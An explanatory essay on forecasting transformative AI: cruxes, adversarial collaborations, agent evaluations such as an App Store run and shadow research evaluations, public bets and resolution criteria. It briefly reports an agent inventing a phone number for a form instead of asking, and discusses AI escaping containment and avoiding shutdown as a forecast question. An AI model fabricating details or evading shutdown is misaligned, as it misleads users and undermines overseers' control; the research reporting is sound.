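Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much learning the answer to a question should reduce the disagreement between two people, on average, whereas value of information (VOI) is about one person. VOD is their disagreement today minus the average disagreement they would have after learning the answer. A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, while one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, meaning the answer will probably increase their disagreement.

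Suppose Ana gives transformative AI by 2040 a 40% chance and Ben gives it 10%. They consider whether AI systems will have run a research lab for six months without human help by the end of 2031. Ana gives this a 50% chance, and would move her 2040 forecast to 60% after a yes and 20% after a no. Ben gives it a 10% chance, and would move his forecast to 55% after a yes and 5% after a no. Their 30-point gap would shrink to 5 points after a yes and 15 after a no.

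Averaging those two gaps requires a single probability for the lab, but Ana and Ben disagree on it. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Ana's odds are 1:1 and Ben's are 1:9, so the mean is 1:3, a probability of 25%. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 15, or 12.5 points.

Now suppose they ask whether most of five AI researchers whom Ana trusts will have halved their own forecasts by 2031. Both give this a 25% chance. Ana would fall to 10% if most have and rise to 50% if they haven't. Ben doesn't trust these researchers, so he would stay at 10% either way.

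| Question | Gap after a yes | Gap after a no | Expected gap | Ana's VOI (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated lab | 5 points | 15 points | 12.5 points | 13% |
| Researchers change their minds | 0 points | 40 points | 30 points | 11% |

Ana would learn about as much from either question, but only the lab would bring her closer to Ben.

The researchers question could not be a convergent crux, because Ana and Ben gave it the same probability. Each person's possible later forecasts, weighted by the probability they give each answer, average to their current forecast. When two people give the answers the same probabilities, the average difference between their later forecasts equals their current difference, so the expected size of the gap can't shrink, though it can grow. So a convergent crux has to be a question to which the two people give different probabilities.

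Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement with KL divergence instead of percentage points. Adding the divergence in both directions gives a simple formula for forecasts a and b:

disagreement = (a − b) × log₂(odds of a / odds of b)

Ana and Ben start with 0.776 bits of disagreement. The lab question would reduce this by 67% on average, to 0.257 bits, while the researchers question would add 23%. The rule about equal probabilities also holds for this measure.

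### The skeptics and the concerned

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. The forecasts concern whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization, rather than when advanced AI will arrive.

The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organizers began recruiting the concerned group from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone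 from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The organizers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four.

The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how politicians and the public reacted to AI that spring.

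Simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. In a closing survey, each group's list of the other side's best arguments largely matched the other side's own list. Some participants complained that the other side had misread them, but most were satisfied with their opponents.

### The strongest shared crux

The most convergent question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by December 31, 2030 that leading AI models can make workable plans to copy themselves without human help, can acquire the resources they need, and can avoid being shut down when running "in the wild".

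Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair of participants whose score was the median of all 121 possible pairs. Both names are aliases.

| Participant | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe by 2100 | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A yes would widen their gap from 22.7 points to about 30, and a no would narrow it to about 19. The combined chance of a yes is 22%, so the narrowing gets more weight, and the question removes an expected 5.35% of their disagreement on the KL measure. The published report gives this as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 points. That figure seems to come from taking 5.35% off the gap, since the probability-weighted average of the two later gaps is about 21.7. By either calculation, the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would narrow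 the gap by about one point on average.

Blake's and Yael's estimates would move in the same direction, Yael's much further, rather than meet in the middle. The median skeptic would have raised the probability of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, after a yes, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from concerned people becoming less worried if years pass without such a finding.

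The question would remove more of the disagreement between other pairs. For example, it would remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a skeptic who gave a yes a 1% chance, and Riley, a concerned participant who gave it 55%. But some concerned participants would have been *less* worried after a yes, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. One skeptic pointed out that a model might only barely have all three abilities.

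The most divergent question, which closely resembled Ana's, was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their probability of catastrophe. The answer would add about 10% to the median pair's disagreement, since most skeptics didn't care what these researchers thought. Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

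Some of the participants' answers were unstable. When asked how they would update if AI caused two escalating disasters, concerned participants gave a median forecast of 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour's. They also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet three of them did change their forecasts that spring because of the policy response.

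### Whether anyone could judge it now

The METR question can resolve as yes on any day before the end of 2030, but it can't resolve as no until then. Most of the benefit would come from a no, so the two groups would have to wait until 2031 for it.

A yes requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, based on evidence from real conditions or tests that closely simulate them. Agents have already broken out of containment and hacked websites, as Aaronson observed, but a dramatic incident wouldn't be enough. Escaping from one test environment could show that a model can evade some controls without showing that it can pay for servers and keep copies of itself running. Anyone who wanted to claim a yes today would need to produce such a conclusion from an evaluator, and would then have to argue about the word "effective", which the terms leave to the evaluator's own standards.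 If evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe.

### Weak cruxes, and what they mean for timelines

Many of the most-discussed events would have done little to reduce disagreement between the groups. The last column gives the share of the median pair's disagreement that each question would remove, so a negative number means their disagreement would grow.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' median chance | Concerned median chance | Disagreement removed |
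|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 65% | −1.0% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |
| AI solves the Collatz conjecture or an open Hilbert or Millennium problem | 20% | 10% | −1.6% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 5% | 20% | 2.8% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software better than itself at writing AI | 2% | 10% | 1.6% |

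The Riemann hypothesis is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list, so after the proof of November 2026 the answer to the third question is very probably yes, although the terms leave that to a panel. Both groups had thought a yes unlikely. But in 2023 the median skeptic expected to put the danger at 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no, and the median concerned participant expected to put it at 20% after a yes and about 24% after a no. By their own forecasts, the proof should hardly have changed their view of the danger.

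Some questions were weak because the threshold was too low. Several participants noted that the US economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s, so another such run wouldn't reveal much about AI. For other questions, participants disagreed about whether a given answer should raise or lower their probability of catastrophe. One longer-range question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070. Ten participants would have raised their probability after a yes, eight would have lowered it, and four wouldn't have changed it. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had kept powerful AI under control.

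The direction is much clearer for timelines, because growth of 15% in a year is close to what people mean by transformative AI. The median concerned participant gave such growth a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%, and every skeptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. A collaboration on timelines should therefore look for earlier events on which the two sides also make different predictions. The questions about the robot and the self-deploying software are better places to start than the coding question, where the medians nearly matched.

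The choice of milestone matters just as much. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to deploy powerful systems. The wording may account for part of the gap. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it would count as displacement if humans deferred to AI advisers who faithfully served them. Still, people who agree about when AI will match human thinking can differ by centuries on when it will displace humans as the main force, so they need to agree on the milestone before they look for cruxes.

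### The joint statement of November 2025

A later attempt dealt with timelines directly. It brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity and the internet did. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none.

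Their joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists what they expect instead. By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Yet none of the five would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. They thought strong AGI, which could do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected that in early 2029 most people would still have jobs and AI wouldn't be able to discover new science independently.

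The AI proofs of 2026 have cast doubt on that last expectation, although mathematics isn't quite science and a human guided the Riemann proof. If the expectation turns out to be wrong, that will count against both camps, since both held it. The statement was possible because the camps agreed, but their agreement also left it with few convergent cruxes, as with Ana and Ben's second question.

The two camps disagree about what happens later. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. On the *AI 2027* side, the median dates for strong AGI at the time of the statement were 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland). Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from feedback in the real world, which would limit the pace. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

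They also differ on which observations count. *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks of AI research tasks, such as RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close automated research is. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmark scores are a poor measure of whether AI can do the job, so a perfect score would change their minds much less. They say their view will have failed if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. These are real concessions, but both events would come so late that they would be of little use as warnings. The statement names no comparable event that would make the *AI 2027* team give up its view.

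One reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, which had not been stated. The reader suggested a test case in which AI does 60% to 70% of AI research work by 2027 but humans still have to supply the ideas. Asterisk's authors had promised to keep working on measures that would tell their two futures apart, and this case would be a good place to start.

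### CRUX and the App Store

Kapoor and Narayanan also help run CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks and closely studies what they do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* on the grounds that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do. Developers can train for any task precise enough to score automatically, while a capable agent may fail a benchmark because of something trivial, such as a test meant to keep out bots.

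In the first experiment, an agent had to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers kept the programming easy because they wanted to test whether the agent could handle certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's reviewers. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use a computer and keep working for days.

The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or technical faults and once because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

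The logs included details that a pass-or-fail score would have left out. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and the app has a sound switch that does nothing. The agent also found, unprompted, a cheaper way to check for Apple's reply, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

This is good evidence that an agent could do the task once, under favorable conditions. It is weaker as a signpost because the main text gives no forecasts from before the run, so readers can't tell whom the result should have surprised. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that a single success is little evidence of how often an agent would succeed.

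### Shadow evaluations

The next experiment addressed the dispute over automated research much more directly, and this time the team recorded predictions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. The agents therefore couldn't look up the answers, and the people grading them had spent months on the same problems. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

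One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the input data for a model that works on tables no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and paid access to processors for experiments. A member of each original team then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a conference, scoring it from 1 to 6.

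The personas paper got a 2 and the tables paper a 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines, and their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests. When several of its detectors failed, the tables agent argued that no such detector could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". The AI reviewers the agents consulted found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

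Before seeing any results, twelve of the paper's coauthors answered a survey about what would happen, though one skipped some of the questions.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Median 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better | Both papers rejected |
| Median 60% chance of at least some findings of interest | Reviewers noted a few minor ones |
| 10 of 12 expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take | Both agents took them |
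| 9 of 11 expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix | The agents fixed all but one, a known OpenClaw bug |
| 7 of 11 expected the agent to cherry-pick or massage results | The team found no sign of this |

The coauthors were about right on the quality of the research and too pessimistic about the engineering and the honesty. But a rejection is quite consistent with a 30% forecast of acceptance. By Christiano's scoring, someone who forecast 30% scores only 0.8 bits better on one rejected paper than someone who forecast 60%. The second rejection adds less than that, because the same model wrote both papers.

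The predictions had events and judges, but nobody stated how the results would change any forecast of when AI will automate research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that progress may not depend on open-ended work of this kind. Someone with short timelines could say that AI companies mostly need engineering, while someone with long timelines could say that judgment is the bottleneck. Both could have stated and quantified these views before the run.

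The results also call for caution because the reviewers were coauthors of the evaluation, knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. It tried to be fair to the agents by giving them an extra day and repeating the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent found better data but used up its budget in just over two days and failed in much the same ways. The team couldn't test what was then Anthropic's best model because the company had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research, and stronger models have come out since.

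The design is more valuable than this first result because the team can repeat it with new papers and new models. None of the *AI 2027* authors was among the coauthors who made predictions, but before the next round, both camps could forecast what share of, say, twenty papers would earn an acceptance by the end of 2027. They could also state how far each outcome would move their dates for automated AI research. If their forecasts differed, they would have the near-term disagreement they failed to find in two days of searching.

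## Public wagers on AI milestones

Two people whose forecasts of an event differ can bet on it. A bet penalizes whoever is wrong and leaves a record that neither side can quietly revise. Wired's *Wanna Bet* (2010) describes most pronouncements about the future as "cheap talk, rarely revisited", because people tend to remember only the few that came true. The article introduced the Long Bets Foundation, which lets a skeptic challenge a prediction and tracks the wager, for decades if necessary.

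Having an opponent also improves a wager's wording, because each side tries to rule out losing on a technicality. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager agreed that August. The "yes" side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. The economist Benjamin Moll, who was betting against such growth, posted the clause about the earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill, on the other side, specified that "per person" means humans only, in case official statistics one day count AI systems in the population.

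### What accepted odds reveal

The yes side of the growth bet put up $60,000 against $240,000. If p is the probability of a yes, that side's expected gain, in thousands of dollars, is:

240p − 60(1 − p) = 300p − 60

This is positive if p is above 20%. The no side gains whatever the yes side loses, so it profits on average if p is below 20%. If both sides were betting to win money, MacAskill and his partners think the chance is above 20%, and Moll and his partner think it is below. The odds don't show how far above or below, because someone who put the chance at 21% and someone who put it at 90% could both have taken MacAskill's side.

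The odds also reflect beliefs only on the day of the agreement. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a writer called Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which is profitable on average if the chance of a crash is above one in six. Remmelt at one point put the chance at one in four, which made the bet worth $2,500 on average. Remmelt later lowered it to one in eight, which implied an expected loss of $1,250, but stuck to the commitment.

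### The main wagers

The table lists the person betting on a yes first.

| Bettors | What counts as a yes | Stakes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil v. Mitch Kapor (2002) | A machine passes their Turing test by 2029 | $20,000 | Open |
| Tomás B. v. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) | At least two of seven AI milestones by January 1, 2026 | $500 v. $500 | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
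| Nathan Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) | The same by January 1, 2030 | $1,500 v. $500 | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Miles Brundage v. Gary Marcus (2024) | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 v. $2,000 | Open |
| Besiroglu v. Daniel Litt (2025) | AI can write top-level number theory papers on its own by March 2030 | $250 v. $750 | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
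| MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen v. Moll and Andrew Ho (2026) | US output per person grows 15% past its earlier peak by the end of 2033 | $60,000 v. $240,000 | Open |

Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil's Turing Test bet was the first that the Long Now Foundation administered, according to *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Under the terms in Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. In each trial, the judges conduct interviews by text and then vote. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes a rule requiring at least three trials per session.

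These rules are much stricter than those of most tests that chatbots have reportedly passed. In 2014, some people claimed that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking, even though he would have won the bet if it had passed under the bet's rules. He expected a long period of dubious claims. By September 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put his chance of winning at 85%.

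**Barnett and Besiroglu.** In 2022 somebody on the forum LessWrong claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000. Five of their seven milestones were high scores on three benchmarks, an Olympiad gold medal and a training run costing $1 billion. The other two were a robot that reliably washes and stacks dishes, and a Tesla that drives itself with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

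Readers objected that the offer didn't contradict the claim. A taker could expect to profit from the 2030 version only if they thought two milestones were more than 75% likely, so someone with a 30% chance of dangerous AI could sensibly refuse. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI and should therefore be much more likely. He also said he expected to lose the 2030 bet, which was consistent with offering it because he and Besiroglu were risking $500 to win $1,500 and needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

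A few months later, AI made a large advance on MATH, one of the three benchmarks. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many required little more than plugging numbers into formulas. He eventually decided that he had reasoned badly about nearly every milestone except the dishwashing robot. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu did so in December, both well before the first deadline.

Over roughly two years, Barnett's median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047. One reader thought losing the bet should have moved him much further, toward the three-to-seven-year claim he had bet against. Barnett disagreed, with some grounds, because he had said when the bets began that he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy. But if losing was weak evidence for short timelines, winning would also have been fairly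 weak evidence against them, so the bet was a poor answer to the original claim.

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had the generality AGI requires. Few wagers specify what a positive result would show. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, and a panel of judges will have broad discretion. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, loses if AI fails more than two tasks. He therefore needs AI to produce, with little or no human help, at least one of the three results that look hardest: the book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery.

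At these odds, Brundage needs a more than 91% chance of winning to come out ahead on average. Anyone who put his chance at 85% would do better on Marcus's side, which is why the terms include a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

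Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote in September that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the judges haven't ruled. One task is to turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The formal Riemann proof two months later suggests that AI is at least close, but the amended terms for that task require success on 20 papers out of 20, and the proof doesn't establish that reliability.

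**Besiroglu and Litt.** By March 2025 Besiroglu had changed sides. He bet Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, that AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper and gets no detailed mathematical guidance, and Litt is the judge.

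By February 2026, Litt had written "I now expect to lose this bet" (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). He conceded in August, days after OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results from its Astra model. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he thought AI would meet the standard very soon but hadn't yet. He had assumed that a system able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. He now thinks that is definitely not true, because the high-quality work AI does is "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

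Litt deserves credit for giving up a bet he was entitled to judge. But an early concession is only a change in forecast, so anyone using these bets as signposts should record it separately from an observation that the event happened.

### Money, waiting and small stakes

The growth bet is the closest of these to a wager on transformative AI itself. Such wagers are awkward because the outcome being bet on can change how much the prize matters. If output per person jumps by 15%, the winners may be living in a much richer world where an extra $100,000 matters less. Suppose a dollar would then be worth half as much to them. The $240,000 prize would be worth as much to them as $120,000 is today, and the break-even probability would rise from 20% to one third. Someone who gave explosive growth a 30% chance should then refuse the bet, even though 30% is well above the original break-even. The terms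 adjust the payments for inflation, which preserves what the money buys but doesn't compensate for the winners needing it less.

If AI kills everyone, a bettor's winnings are worth nothing, whatever the odds. One reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer asked what there would be to win, since neither side would still care about the bet after AGI arrived.

Long wagers also have an opportunity cost. Helm-Burger stood to make $500 on $1,500 over nearly eight years, a return of less than 4% a year even if the win was certain. One commenter said an index fund would probably do better. Prediction markets have the same problem. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a Manifold trader who had pushed the price of an Olympiad gold from 58% down to 40% called the trade a steal, but complained that it would tie up money for years. If enough traders stay away for that reason, a wrong price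 can last. Manifold was considering small interest-free loans, and side markets on what the price would be at an earlier date.

Bettors can avoid locking up capital by trusting each other. The growth bet is explicitly an honor commitment with no escrow, though the losers might not have to pay until 2034. Barnett and Besiroglu offered a series of two-year contracts instead of a single long one.

Small stakes are easier to arrange but reveal less about the bettor's beliefs. Helm-Burger took the bet to show a sincere belief, and said the money wouldn't change much about the next three years. For people with a public reputation, the larger stake may be their credibility, which Barnett worried about losing. That risk also gives them a reason not to bet. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him a million-dollar bet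 and, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, relayed an investor's offer to raise it to ten million. Musk did not answer that challenge or a second million-dollar one in 2026. His silence is weak evidence about his beliefs, because he may have had many reasons to ignore Marcus.

It is also unclear why only two people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, even though many LessWrong users professed short timelines. One reader suspected that people didn't really believe what they said. Barnett thought that few had noticed how easy the benchmarks were. The poor return would have put some off too.

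### Paying up front

The best-known solution is for the person who doubts the disaster to pay first. In *January 2025 updates* (2025), Chugg reports giving Greg Colbourn $1,000 in December 2024, in return for $2,000 in January 2030 if AI hasn't killed everyone. Colbourn can use the money while he still expects it to be useful. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Being paid first would also suit someone who expects transformative AI to make money unimportant.

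This bet is hard to distinguish from a loan. Doubling $1,000 in about five years amounts to interest of nearly 15% a year. If Colbourn could borrow at 10%, he should take that loan instead, however likely he thinks the catastrophe is, because he wouldn't have to repay either debt after it. Accepting 15% might mean that he expects the world to end, or only that he needs cash and has no cheaper lender.

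Colbourn also made a €10,000 bet of this kind with Vasco Grilo, a frequent bettor against short timelines. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, one person said the only loans they could get were backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. Another commenter raised the problem of collateral. A lender who has to wait years for repayment may want some security, but a borrower who has to lock up twice the amount they receive could have spent their own money instead.

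### Betting on something sooner

Another fix is to bet on an ordinary event that would follow from fast AI progress and should resolve while money is still useful. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, Grilo (2025) wagered that US unemployment in 2027 would stay below 8%. A recession could push it higher regardless of AI, so Grilo could lose despite being right about timelines, and he could also win despite being wrong. One commenter argued that even AGI might not produce 8% unemployment so soon, because robotics would lag behind and companies could afford to keep people on.

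The writer Freddie deBoer tried to avoid this problem by using a list of measures. In February 2026 he offered Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a wager that the US economy would still be "normal" in February 2029. He preferred economic data to terms like AGI because undefined terms "let people move the goalposts endlessly" (quoted by Kling in *AI and the Economy*). DeBoer would win only if every condition held, including unemployment of no more than 18% and no official job category losing half its jobs.

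Most of deBoer's limits are very wide. Productivity could grow by 20% over the three years, or about 6% a year, without him losing the bet. Growth that fast would be remarkable, and many people would credit AI for it. The condition on job categories looks risky, however. zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, agreed with deBoer on everything else, but thought some categories were small enough to halve without any great upheaval. A Manifold market on what would happen if Alexander had accepted gave deBoer a 60% chance of winning, but that figure doesn't show how much of the doubt was about the economy staying normal and how much was about one small occupation.

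### Finding something to disagree about

Christiano and Yudkowsky held very different theories of how AI would develop, but they struggled to find anything near-term on which their predictions differed. This was a more basic problem, which no payment scheme would have solved.

Yudkowsky began by naming three events he thought were more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a developer spending $10 trillion to train a single model, and the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect the first, and he expected the second only after people had faced the main danger from AI, so the third was the remaining candidate for a bet.

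They did disagree on this, and Christiano was happy to bet. But Yudkowsky could win only when the end was too close for four more years of growth. Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky if, for example, the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that it was "kind of unsatisfying not to pay out until right before the end". They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

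Christiano and Yudkowsky ended up betting on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano acknowledged that this had little bearing on most of their disagreements. Both were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and companies had invested too little in the field for the result to test his views about fields with heavy investment. He thought many other questions would test those views, but they couldn't find one on which they disagreed.

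Barnett and Besiroglu had faced a version of this problem too. They picked benchmarks because people expecting a sudden takeoff and people expecting a gradual one could both accept that AI would do well on them before AGI. That made the bet acceptable to more people, but it also made the result weak evidence about which kind of takeoff to expect. Even then, the person whose post had prompted the offer could imagine AI improving itself explosively through software engineering while self-driving cars still didn't work. Barnett concluded that writing good bets about timelines is "actually really damn hard".

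Christiano suggested that worldviews usually get "modestly undermined" rather than falsified. If so, he and Yudkowsky might have learned more from a dozen small bets on milder events. One candidate was a training run costing $1 billion, which Christiano assumed he considered much more likely than Yudkowsky did. They never agreed on a set of such bets. When the Olympiad bet resolved, one reader who had followed the argument said they had lost track of the underlying disagreement.

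## Writing criteria that can be resolved

A badly worded bet can fail to settle a disagreement. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a 2016 bet whose terms included "regularly sell" and "restaurant". Nobody had defined those words, so near the end of 2021 it was quite unclear how the bet should resolve, and an arbiter had to add definitions that should have been there from the start.

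Forecasters use "operationalization" to mean turning a vague idea into a question that observation can settle. This produces resolution criteria, the written rules that determine whether the question resolves as yes, no or void.

### The parts of a question

Complete criteria specify the event, the threshold it has to reach, and the deadline. They name the source for the result and the judge who will rule on unclear cases. They also set the test conditions, such as how much time, money or human help the AI may have, and specify what happens if the source fails, since tests and institutions sometimes disappear.

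The deadline is the easiest part of a question to forget. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* recommends putting it in the question itself, so that it isn't lost when someone copies the question into a spreadsheet. It also advises against summarizing the fine print of a prediction market question, because a summary tends to omit the edge cases that decide close calls.

Even a stated deadline can be ambiguous. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 model on September 23 and published them on November 9. A question about what evaluators would find "by the end of October" could therefore resolve either way, depending on whether the deadline applies to the finding or to its publication.

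### The clairvoyance test

A common check on a draft question is to imagine giving it to a clairvoyant. If she would have to ask what you meant before answering, the question is still too vague. The decision analyst Ron Howard described the clairvoyant as someone who knows every event and every measurable quantity, past and future, but has no judgment, so she can't tell you whether a novel is good.

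The guide *'Operationalizable' questions* quotes examples from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because nobody has said how to tell such a goal from one that humans supplied. "Will the US decline as a world power?" also fails, and Tetlock would replace it with narrower questions, such as whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050. A clairvoyant could answer that one immediately. But the US could lose first place without declining, just because another country grew faster, so Tetlock wants several questions on the theme.

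Almost any question can technically pass the clairvoyant test if it is to be resolved by a panel of judges, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's decision as well as what the AI will do. For example, one task in the bet between Marcus and Brundage is for an AI to write a Pulitzer-caliber book. The clairvoyant can't say whether an AI will do that, but she can say how the bet's panel of judges will vote.

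### A drafting template

In the conditional trees study, McCaslin and colleagues drafted questions outside the interviews because they thought drafting was a poor use of experts' time and not what experts were best at. For each idea, one writer drafted several versions. The rest of the team commented, the interviewer had the final say, and the expert could then give feedback on the result.

Their template required writers to compare the versions of a question before choosing one. A writer considered how much of the original idea each version captured, and how efficiently. She imagined false positives, where the question resolves yes although what the expert had in mind hasn't happened, and false negatives, where it has happened but the question resolves no. She also considered how easily someone could judge the outcome and how much effort a forecaster would need to understand the question.

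Here is how the comparison might go for the vague claim that "AI can do freelance work".

| Version | False positive | False negative | Ease of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large freelance site reports that AI agents earned 20% of its payments | The site counts people who use AI as agents | Clients leave the site and use AI directly | Depends on what the site chooses to publish |
| Most of 500 surveyed clients say AI did their last job as well as a freelancer would have | Clients give AI only the easy jobs | Clients don't know that their freelancer used AI | Somebody has to pay for the survey |
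| An AI agent completes 40% of a fixed set of past freelance projects | The developer trained its model on very similar projects | Graders reject good work because it looks unfamiliar | Good, if an independent group publishes scores |

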